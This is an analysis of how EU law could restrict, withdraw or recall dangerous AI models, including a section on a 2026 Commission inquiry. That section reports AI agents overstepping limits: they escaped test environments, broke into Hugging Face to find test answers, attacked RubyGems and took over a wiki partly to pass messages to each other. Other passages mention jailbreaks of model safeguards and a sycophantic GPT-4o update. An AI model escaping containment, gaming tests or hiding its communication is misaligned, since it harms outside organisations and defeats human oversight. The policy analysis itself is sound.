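The DSA's procedure for temporarily suspending a platform is too slow for an emergency. The comment period alone takes almost three weeks, and exhausting the Commission's other powers first could take months or years. After riots in France in July 2023, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner in charge of the DSA, nevertheless suggested that the EU could ban platforms that did not remove hateful content immediately. When more than 60 civil society groups asked him to clarify this, he replied that a temporary suspension was a last resort and a matter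 for the courts.

### How the three powers compare

| | Crisis mechanism (Article 36) | Interim measures (Article 70) | Court-ordered block (Articles 51(3) and 82) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Serious threat to public security or health | Urgent risk of serious damage to users | Serious harm that no other power can prevent |
| Infringement | Not required | Prima facie finding | Continuing, and involving a crime that threatens life or safety |
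| Who decides | Commission, on the Board's recommendation | Commission | National court, after requests from the Commission and the national regulator |
| Who chooses the measure | The company | Commission | Court |
| Duration | 3 months, with an extension of up to 3 more | Fixed period, renewable | 4 weeks, renewable within a limit |
| Plausible time to a first decision | 2 to 4 days | 1 to 2 weeks | Months or years |

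The estimate for Article 36 assumes that the Commission already has its evidence and that the Board uses its full 48 hours. The estimate for Article 70 comes from the TikTok Lite case, in which the Commission could probably have issued an order within about ten days of its first request. An order could take months if the infringement were harder to show.

Article 36 is therefore probably the fastest of the three, but its speed is less useful than it seems because the decision only starts a process in which the company chooses the measure. A cooperative company would probably have acted if asked informally, while an uncooperative one might offer a weak measure within a week and leave the Commission arguing about it for the rest of the three months.

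The crisis mechanism is most useful when several services contribute to the same threat. In the virus example, the toxic remedy might spread through ChatGPT, Google Search, TikTok and X at once. A single decision could require all four companies to act and report, whereas interim measures would need a separate case and suspected infringement for each. If one company then did almost nothing, the Commission could look for a breach of the company's ordinary duty to reduce risks and threaten it with an interim order.

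## What an order can stop in practice

If the Commission validly orders a provider to take a dangerous model off the EU market and the provider is willing to obey, how much of the danger goes away depends mainly on who holds working copies of the model.

| Form of release | Who must act | What can stop within hours | What continues | What "recall" could mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only on the developer's servers | The developer | All access | Use of answers people already have | Cutting off existing customers |
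| Also through cloud companies and other firms' products | The developer and each host | Nearly all access | Copies on customers' own machines | Ending access through every host and disabling customers' copies |
| Weights that anyone can download | The developer, hosting websites and everyone with a copy | The official download and the large hosted services | Downloaded copies and modified versions | Asking people to delete their copies |

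### On the developer's own servers

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers in an evening, even if it has a huge number of users. The best evidence is the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 pm Washington time. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that a source told Fortune the company had 90 minutes to comply.

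In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply at 9:58 pm and an error a minute later. For this user at least, the shutdown took a little over four and a half hours.

An EU order could work just as quickly. It would not undo what the model had already done, so an attacker who had obtained working malware that afternoon would still have it.

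### Cloud hosts and other firms' products

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offered Fable 5 to their cloud customers. Amazon normally runs the models it hosts in accounts that their developers cannot enter, so Anthropic needed Amazon's help to cut off access. In a status notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), Amazon said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions".

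An EU order would also have to go through the provider, because Article 93 covers only requests to providers. A cloud company that merely hosts a model is not even a "distributor" under the Act, since the text from Osborne Clarke defines a distributor as someone who supplies an AI system.

The developer therefore depends on its contracts with the companies that host its model. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of the controls that AI platforms offer, found that Amazon, Google and OpenAI have documented procedures for retiring models. Amazon and OpenAI give customers notice and help or time to move to another model, which is sensible for an old model but not for a dangerous one. Google has separate terms for revoking access to some advanced models, including Fable and Mythos. If a host delayed withdrawing a model, the developer could argue that it had done all it could. A fine would then be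 hard to justify, because fines require intent or negligence.

The effects then reach companies that have built the model into their products. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, was among the products that immediately lost access to Fable 5, according to The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026). 9to5Mac reported that in Anthropic's own apps, new sessions moved to the user's default model or the older Opus 4.8, while open sessions ended with an error. Other companies' software also got errors until someone switched it to a different model.

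Some companies may not know which models their suppliers use. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check whether a supplier could keep sending requests to a suspended model. It also advised them to record when access stopped and which model replaced the suspended one. In an EU case, such records could help the Commission check whether its order had worked.

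Copies on customers' own machines are harder to recall. Mistral, for example, lets business customers run some of its models on their own servers, so a recall would require it to disable those copies or get the customers to delete them. This is manageable if the provider knows who its customers are and they have good reason to cooperate. A bank would probably delete a model that the Commission had declared dangerous, if only because its own supervisor would ask about it.

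### Weights that anyone can download

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can effectively recall the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that there is no way to roll back all existing copies. Hosting websites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes it much harder for many casual users to get, but determined users can look for a copy elsewhere.

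In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a model called WizardLM-2 and soon withdrew it because they had forgotten to test it for toxic output. Other people who had already downloaded the weights put them back online.

In theory, a recall could consist of a public appeal to delete the model. Like a toy recall, it would rely on owners to cooperate, but someone who downloaded a model to attack a power grid would want to keep it, whereas parents want to get rid of a dangerous toy.

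An order could still be worthwhile because it would end the official download and, if hosts cooperated, the large commercial services that run the model for people without powerful computers. Under the DSA, national authorities can order websites to remove illegal content, but a withdrawal request binds only the provider, so it is doubtful that it would make a volunteer's copy illegal.

Modified versions make this harder. People adapt published models by fine-tuning them (training them a little further), merging them or compressing them to run on smaller machines. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that public repositories hold millions of models, many derived from a fairly small number of originals. Most people who make such versions use far less than a third of the original training compute, so under the Commission's rule of thumb they do not become model providers,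 and Article 93 does not cover them. Even a complete list of known versions from the original developer would soon be out of date.

Developers can try to put a "fingerprint" in the weights that identifies later versions, and they can monitor public websites for these versions. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes both methods as useful but incomplete, because fingerprints are harder to preserve once users can change the weights, and monitoring public websites doesn't reveal private copies.

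Requiring a safer version would not solve the problem either, because nobody has to install it. Users can also remove safeguards easily. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) summarises research which found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse techniques meant to make models resist misuse. It also mentions a more promising approach, filtering dangerous topics out of the training data, but developers have to do this before training.

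An order against a downloadable model is therefore most useful before release. A day's delay matters little for a model on the developer's servers, but it could be decisive if the developer plans to publish the weights tomorrow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws the same conclusion about risk management in general. It also reports an August 2025 test in which OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's leading closed model on troubleshooting and practical knowledge relevant to biological risks.

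Downloadable models also limit what withdrawing a closed model can achieve. In late 2025, the best downloadable models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If a closed model is dangerous because of what it can do, withdrawing it may only give the EU some months before a model with similar abilities can be downloaded. Those months could still be very useful, for instance for repairing vulnerable software.

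### Blocking a model only in the EU

An order under Article 93 concerns the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking users in the EU and continuing to offer the model everywhere else. Providers can identify most EU users from their internet addresses, billing details or phone numbers. Cutting off foreign nationals, as the US order required in June, is harder. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

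But users can get around location checks with virtual private networks (VPNs), which make them appear to be in another country. Interest in VPNs jumped in Italy when OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there in 2023. A provider probably would not have to stop every such user. In a 2019 case about removing search results, the Court of Justice did not require Google to remove them worldwide. It did expect measures that would prevent, or at least seriously discourage, people in the EU from finding the results through versions of Google for other countries. A similar standard would make sense for models.

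Business customers create a larger loophole. If an American company builds a travel app on a model and sells it in France, the model's provider may see only requests from a server in Virginia. A French company can often run a model in a cloud company's American data centre. Blocking European data centres would therefore miss some EU customers and cut off some non-EU ones. A well-drafted order would require the provider to check where its customers are and to make those customers stop serving the EU.

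Licences can also exclude a region. Meta's licence for Llama 4 does not give people who live in the EU or companies based there the right to use the model itself, although they may use products that contain it. This deters large companies, which have lawyers, but the model files still work in the EU.

The most serious limit is that harm can come from outside the EU. A criminal in Brazil could use a model that is blocked in Europe to attack a hospital in Lisbon. An EU block protects people much better from a model they use themselves, such as a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, than from an attack by someone else. To guard against such attacks, the Commission would need the provider to act worldwide, and it would probably have to rely on persuasion or on other governments.

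### Reaching a provider outside the EU

Article 54 requires most non-EU providers to have a representative in the EU, whom the Commission can address in addition to the provider or instead of it. The Commission could therefore deliver an order within the EU without waiting for the provider's office abroad to open.

The representative has to cooperate and supply documents, but it usually cannot switch off the model. If it has reason to believe that the provider is breaking its obligations, it must end its mandate and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a useful warning, but in a confrontation it could leave the Commission without a contact in the EU just as the provider stops cooperating. The provider would then presumably have to appoint a new representative, and the Commission could request this. Providers of free and open-source models need no representative unless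 the model poses systemic risk.

Collecting a fine is easiest if the provider has money or property in the EU. The European Commission's procedural regulation allows a member state to take steps to collect a fine at the Commission's request. The large American developers have subsidiaries and many paying customers in Europe, so there would be something to collect from. Collecting a fine outside the EU is much harder, because American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no EU establishment, has largely ignored more than €90 million in fines and penalties from French, Greek, Italian and Dutch data protection regulators.

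Companies will often worry more about losing European business than about the fine. A company that sells ten models in the EU has little reason to risk its relationship with regulators and customers over one of them, and few banks or governments would want to keep using a model after the Commission had ordered its withdrawal. But the Commission cannot ban the other nine models merely because the company defied an order about one.

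This leverage is weakest against a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe. DeepSeek had already published the weights of its R1 model when Italy's data protection regulator acted against the company in January 2025. By then Microsoft was offering R1 on its own cloud, and the order against DeepSeek did not affect that service.

### The cost of a sudden withdrawal

The shutdown in June did limited damage because Fable 5 was only three days old. Forrester's *Total Recall* says most businesses had not yet built it into their products in any meaningful way, and warns that the next suspension might come later in a model's life. But Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration among cybersecurity companies that had hoped to use Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws before attackers found them.

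An order against a model that had been on the market for two years could be much more disruptive. For example, a hospital's doctors might be using it to write discharge letters and summarise patients' histories. The supplier might be able to switch to another model in an hour, but someone would have to check that the new one did not leave out allergies or confuse doses. If the hospital had cut its typing staff, it could not easily return to its old way of working.

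The law could also slow the switch to another model. Once the high-risk rules apply, an unplanned change that affects a system's compliance counts as a "substantial modification", which generally requires a new assessment. Replacing the model inside a diagnostic tool could easily qualify. The supplier would then have to turn the tool off or use a replacement that nobody had assessed.

A public body may still have work to do after a model is withdrawn. If a benefits office has used the model to help decide thousands of claims, withdrawal stops new errors but does not identify the people the office has already wrongly refused. *AI Debris* (2026) proposes a procedure that includes preserving a record of the decisions a system influenced and naming someone responsible for the remaining risks. It suggests writing the procedure into procurement contracts. It also predicts that only organisations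 with little to hide would adopt the procedure unless people who report problems have some legal protection.

The Commission would have to weigh the harm a withdrawal would cause when deciding whether it was "necessary and appropriate". It could sometimes reduce that harm by staggering the order, so that the public lost access the same evening and hospitals a week later. A delay for hospitals would be reasonable if the danger came from anonymous users, but not if the model was giving doctors false information.

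Preparation would help more than a well-designed order. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls for response plans tailored to providers, deployers and regulators, and for exercises to test them in advance. The plans would cover decisions such as when to revoke access or return to an earlier version. A hospital that has practised working without its model for a day will cope much better if it loses access to the model in a crisis.

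### Milder measures

Proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. If the model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers, the Commission has several options short of withdrawal.

A provider can quickly limit who uses a model if it already knows which customers it trusts. On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 stayed off (Constantin, 2026, *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders*). The version with fewer safeguards came back first because Anthropic could control who used it. In *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, Nordqvist (2026) expected more than 100 organisations to get access, but noted that the government had not explained in detail how it chose them. The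 Commission would have to give better reasons, especially if it let one company use a model and refused its competitor.

Disabling one capability is more precise but can take longer. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a filter that blocks the reported way around the model's safeguards in over 99 percent of cases. That figure covers only the one technique, and the filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. For a broader danger, such as help with nerve agents, the provider would have to test the fix against many techniques before anyone could trust it.

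The provider can also return to an earlier version. In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI reversed it three days later, but by then some companies' applications had passed the model's answers on to customers, according to tianpan.co's *The AI Rollback Ritual* (2026). Cloud engineers regularly use rollbacks, which made up 15.2 percent of the fixes in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025). In one example, the rollback applied only to users in certain regions. Most of the problems in the study were software faults, however. A rollback helps only if the update introduced the problem, and an older version may well have the same dangerous ability.

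The Commission should also consider what other models can do. Anthropic's tests found that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that had prompted the US order. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the argument is sound. If anyone can get the same help elsewhere, withdrawing one model is just as disruptive but removes little of the danger. Anthropic has begun to draft a scale for rating ways around safeguards with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. The first criterion is how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do. The others are how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

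The Commission can also use these measures in sequence. If the danger is serious and poorly understood, it could justify a complete suspension on the first evening, with users moved to an older model if that model is safe. It could then let trusted users back in after a few days and everyone else once a filter has passed independent tests.

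## The 2026 inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission's inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic is the first serious test of its powers over model providers. It began after both companies disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had left test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. By early December 2026, more than four months later, the Commission had sent both companies formal questions but had not opened proceedings or announced a restriction, withdrawal or recall of any model. The delay is partly due to uncertainty over whether the AI Act covers a model that its developer is only testing.

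### The break-ins

In mid-July Hugging Face announced that it had found and stopped an AI agent in its systems. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well they could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards removed. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

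The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and a more capable research prototype, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. By 28 July, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it.

The news prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, models had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. The incidents involved Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model.

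The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find them until 24 July, so the earliest went unnoticed for at least 85 days. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by the time it published had not noticed anything either.

More cases emerged in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, partly to pass messages to each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. Cornelißen reports that on 11 September researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, a library of software packages.

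### From the first briefing to December

On 31 July, Commission officials said that both companies had briefed the Commission before making their July disclosures public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the incidents, so it must have briefed the Commission within those six days. The officials did not give the date of the briefing, so it is unclear whether Anthropic met the code of practice's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, if the deadline applied to these tests at all.

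The enforcement powers took effect two days later, on 2 August. The Commission first used them in the week of 26 August, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protected their models from theft, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation.

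Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients but told Euractiv that some providers had not received a safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. That description fits OpenAI and Anthropic. If they were among those left out, they got formal questions later than some companies with no known incident, even though their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

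The Commission kept up its informal contacts in September. It confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when it had received the report. By 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and was testing both, according to Cornelißen. On 11 September the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order".

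On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests covered, among other things, whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not escape. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies had already voluntarily provided documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

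On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the position as unchanged on 6 December.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since OpenAI's disclosure |
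| --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in | 0 |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three incidents | 9 |
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | 12 |
| 26 August | Virkkunen confirms the first information requests | 36 |
| 14 October | Euronews reports requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | 85 |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that proceedings could open that month or in January | 136 |

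Opening proceedings would be the first formal step towards a fine. It would also end the Commission's power to order new interim measures in the case.

### Does the AI Act cover testing?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3 also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

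Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at William Fry, considers this decisive. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He believes the legislators never envisaged agents escaping from tests.

The Commission's side has suggested at least three ways around the exclusion:

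- An unnamed official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could do so if a model escaped and affected the EU market.
- The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including this kind of testing, might count as placing it on the market, depending on the case.
- People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

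The official's argument has little support in the Act's text, though it is intuitive, and the Commission reportedly compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Placing a model on the market involves supplying it to someone, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face when its models broke in. The exception for real-world testing does not fit an accidental escape well either, because the Act defines such testing as trying out an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies.

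The argument about internal use has some support in the Commission's guidelines, under which an internal model can count as on the market if it affects the rights of people in the EU. The Hugging Face incident affected customers in the EU, according to Euronews, so the Commission could argue that it met this condition. However, the guidelines are not binding and cannot narrow an exclusion in the Act.

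The risk-assessment argument is the most promising, at least for models already on the market. The Article 55 duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks covers risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its supply and use. The exclusion in Article 2(8) applies only to testing before release, so it would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the market when OpenAI ran the test.

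OpenAI might reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards, which it had never sold. This argument would probably not help much, because the Commission regards later changes to a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. The Commission would still have to show that OpenAI's risk assessment was inadequate, since an escape alone does not prove that.

The prototype is a much harder case because OpenAI never placed it on the market. The Next Web notes that OpenAI considered the prototype chiefly responsible for the break-in, so OpenAI could argue that most of the harm came from a model outside the Act. The Commission's best answer might be that a provider must consider how the prototypes it runs alongside a released model could make that model more dangerous.

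Anthropic's position is similarly mixed. It did not publish a date for each incident, so it is unclear which of its models were on the market at the time. But its own account would help the Commission establish the facts, because Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

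Timing is also a problem, even if the Act covers the tests. The companies already had duties under the Act, but the July disclosures concerned events before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not allow a heavier penalty than the one that applied at the time of the offence, so a court might overturn a fine for the break-ins themselves. The Commission would be safer relying on failures that continued after 2 August, such as a risk assessment that the company had not corrected, or on misleading answers to its questions.

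Supporters of a broader reading worry about what happens if the Commission loses. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that the law would need updating if the exclusion covered escaped models. He said that deciding case by case was "not enough for legal certainty". Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argued that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. These are good reasons to change the law if necessary, but they do not determine what it currently means.

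### Dangerous models that stay inside a company

A developer might train a model that is extremely good at designing pathogens and let only its own researchers use it. If the exclusions apply, Article 55 would not require the developer to evaluate the model, protect it from theft or report an incident involving it, even if the model is more dangerous than anything on the market.

The Commission might still know that the model exists because, according to its help desk, providers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Commission can cite this duty as evidence that the Act is concerned with models before release. The developer could answer that early notification is meant to prepare for a release, so it does not bring the other duties forward, especially if no release is planned.

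Even if a court agreed that the Act covered the pathogen model, the Commission's strongest measures would hardly help, because there would be no supply on the EU market to restrict or withdraw. An interim measure might block a future release, but it would not obviously prevent researchers from using the model in the meantime. The Commission could try to request better containment as a mitigation measure, but only after an evaluation. Neither Article 93 nor the interim measures clause expressly allows the Commission to order a company to stop training a model or using it internally.

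Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. Article 93 shows that he is wrong about released models, but he is right in practice about a model like OpenAI's prototype.

The exclusion may not be permanent. If the developer used the pathogen model to screen dangerous questions in its public chatbot, the model could become essential to a service, and the Commission would then have a good argument that the model was on the market. If the developer used it to write some of the chatbot's code, its status would be less clear. If the developer used it only for research on the next generation of models, the developer could probably keep relying on the exclusion for years.

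In the meantime, Article 2(8) still requires research and testing to comply with other EU law, and a break-in that exposed people's data could lead to a data protection case. But those other laws mostly deal with harm after it happens. Lagodinsky told MLex that the danger begins with "technological availability", before any public release.

### How quickly the Commission moved

The Commission first used its new powers within about three and a half weeks. Its formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic became public 73 days after those powers began, and the report that proceedings might follow came 51 days later. If proceedings open between 7 December and the end of January, they will start 139 to 194 days after OpenAI's disclosure, and a fine would take longer.

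This is slow, but there are several innocent explanations. The Commission prefers to start with informal dialogue, was using new powers for the first time, and had good reason to be careful about its legal position. There was also no obvious emergency left to stop. OpenAI had deactivated the prototype before the enforcement powers began, and Anthropic had stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs of trouble.

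The case is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the Commission could take a model off the market. The Commission has not publicly sought a restriction, and it said it had "only" sent information requests, which suggests that it had not formally demanded access to the models for an evaluation either. It might respond much faster to a model that was still causing harm, but it might also face problems that have not arisen in this case, such as a provider that refuses to switch the model off.

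The delay before anyone told the Commission is at least as worrying as the delay afterwards, and faster procedures in Brussels would not help with incidents that nobody has noticed. At least one of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed for as long as the period between OpenAI's disclosure and the formal requests becoming public. Outside researchers found the wiki takeover, and Anthropic began its review only because of what had happened at OpenAI. According to Euronews, members of the scientific panel have warned that many incidents may go unreported.

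## How fast the powers could work in one emergency

The Commission's internal rules for adopting decisions, which are separate from the AI Act, partly determine how quickly it could act against a model that was still causing harm. Under these rules, it could adopt an order within about two days, even over a weekend, but only if its President and senior officials used every shortcut the rules allow.

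### How the Commission adopts a decision

The AI Act gives its powers to "the Commission", which legally means the 27 commissioners acting together. Officials in the AI Office can draft an order against a model, but the commissioners normally have to adopt it. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3080* (2024) contains the rules of procedure, which offer several routes:

| Route | Minimum time for the commissioners | Main obstacle |
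| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary written procedure | 5 working days | Any commissioner can suspend it |
| Expedited written procedure | 3 working days | The President must authorise it, and any commissioner can suspend it |
| Urgent written procedure | None | The same |
| Extraordinary meeting | None | The President must call it, and 14 commissioners must vote in favour if there is a vote |
| One commissioner acting for all | None | The commissioners must first have authorised it |

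In a written procedure, the commissioners receive the text and a deadline. If nobody objects, the decision is adopted when the deadline passes, which could be a few hours later in an urgent case. But a single commissioner can suspend the procedure by giving reasons. A commissioner worried about American tariffs, for example, could hold up an order against an American company. The President could then call an extraordinary meeting, where a majority can adopt the decision. In exceptional circumstances, commissioners can take part remotely.

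Leaving the decision to one commissioner would not save much time. A standing authorisation can cover only "management or administrative acts of a routine and recurring nature", and taking a model off the market is hardly routine. A one-off authorisation has to go on the agenda of a meeting, and the commissioners must settle the substance of the measure themselves. The Court of Justice has drawn a similar distinction in competition law. In 1986 it allowed a single commissioner to order an inspection, but in 1994 it held that the commissioners must jointly adopt a decision that finds an infringement and sets out what companies must do. One commissioner or a senior official could therefore plausibly sign an information request, but an order to withdraw a model should go to all 27 commissioners.

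### Consultation, legal review and notification

The AI Office has to consult other departments with a legitimate interest in a draft before the commissioners see it. For an order that affects hospitals and an American company, these might include the departments for health and trade. They normally get at least ten working days to respond. If an ordinary written procedure follows, internal approval alone would take three weeks.

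A fast-track consultation normally takes at least 48 hours, but the Secretariat-General, which coordinates the Commission's work, can shorten it further. A department that does not reply in time counts as agreeing. Officials must not request a fast track to make up for administrative delay, so they might have trouble justifying one if they had failed to act on a warning for a month.

The Commission's Legal Service must also review the draft, including for compatibility with fundamental rights. A written procedure normally cannot start without the Legal Service's approval, but if the commissioners agree on the text at a meeting, they can finalise it in writing without that approval. Doing so would be a considerable risk, because the Legal Service would later have to defend the order in court.

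Translation should not cause much delay if the company can be notified in English. The order takes effect on notification, and the European Commission's procedural regulation provides for sending documents digitally with a qualified electronic signature, so physical delivery is not needed.

Because time periods begin on the next working day, a company given six hours on a Sunday could argue that the six hours started on Monday. The Commission would do better to require the company to stop supplying the model immediately.

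### Staff and out-of-hours cover

The AI Office would have to prepare all this with a small technical team. Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so it would be better equipped for a cyberattack on hospitals than for a danger involving pathogens. Other counts from July 2026 put the safety team at 36 or 38.

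Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources did not match its tasks, The Next Web reports. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* describes a plan to hire 53 more people for centralised enforcement and a regulatory sandbox (a supervised space for testing AI), not specifically for emergencies. The think tank Pour Demain, in a report that Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

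The AI Office can hire only EU citizens and faces pressure to balance nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and few Europeans have the technical expertise it needs. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends paying AI experts in government almost as much as industry does. Higher pay would help with recruitment, but the Office still could not hire American or British evaluators.

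Outside help is also limited. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) acknowledges that most leading organisations that test models before release are based outside the EU. It promises support for an EU evaluation capacity, but not until 2027. Euronews (2026) reported in July that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have preferred to work with the UK's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power over them. The institute might know more about a dangerous model than the AI Office does, but it would need permission to share confidential results.

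It is unclear who at the AI Office would answer an emergency call outside working hours. The European Commission's rules of procedure set general duties, requiring staff to support standby arrangements throughout the year and commissioners to provide cover "at certain times of year". When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it listed tools for complaints and whistleblowers but no emergency number. It may well have unpublished arrangements.

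Keeping one technical expert at a desk around the clock takes about five people, including cover for weekends and holidays, which would be an eighth of the safety unit. An on-call rota would take much less staff time and would probably be good enough if the person on call could reach the Legal Service and Virkkunen's office.

### How the EU's crisis frameworks would connect

The EU would probably treat attacks on hospitals first as a cybersecurity crisis and only later as an AI case. Under NIS2, the EU's main cybersecurity law, covered hospitals must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. These reports go to national cybersecurity teams, which exchange technical information through an EU network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, brings together the national authorities that manage large cyber crises.

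The EU's Cyber Blueprint, revised in 2025, sets out who does what in a cyber crisis. Countries can request help from the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a pool of private companies that respond to serious incidents. The Commission's rapid alert system, ARGUS, lets its departments share information during a crisis. The country that holds the Council presidency can activate the Integrated Political Crisis Response to coordinate governments and EU institutions at the political level.

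These frameworks could get help to a hospital within hours, but none of them gives anyone the power to order a company to switch off a model. They would mainly help the AI Office by providing evidence. A national team that examined a hacked server might be able to tell from logs or access keys which model the attackers had used.

Somebody would have to recognise the significance of those logs and tell the AI Office, and this is probably the weakest step. The Action Plan encourages cybersecurity authorities to cooperate with the AI Board, and asks ENISA to explore ways of sharing threat intelligence with AI companies. Both are sensible preparation, but neither sets up a way to alert the AI Office in an emergency. It helps that the AI Office and the Commission's cybersecurity officials belong to the same department.

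The EU has also proposed coordinating its crisis structures more closely in general. According to EUbusiness, its Preparedness Union Strategy includes an EU Crisis Hub, regular EU-wide exercises and emergency protocols with businesses. The protocols are meant to secure essential goods and production, but the same approach could work for AI. A protocol could name the person at each developer who can suspend a model at night and specify the evidence that person would need.

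### Exercises and proposals for an AI emergency plan

The EU practised part of such a response in Cyber Europe 2026, an exercise on attacks against railways and shipping. It was the first EU-wide test of the revised Blueprint, according to Digital Watch's *EU tests cyber crisis response for rail and maritime networks* (2026). Participants had to deal with ransomware at transport authorities and ticketing services, and with leaked passenger information. They also followed ENISA's procedures for calling in the Cybersecurity Reserve, as Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* (2026) describes. France had already held an exercise on AI and cyber crises at the AI Action Summit in February 2025. *AI & Cyber* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, contains the scenario.

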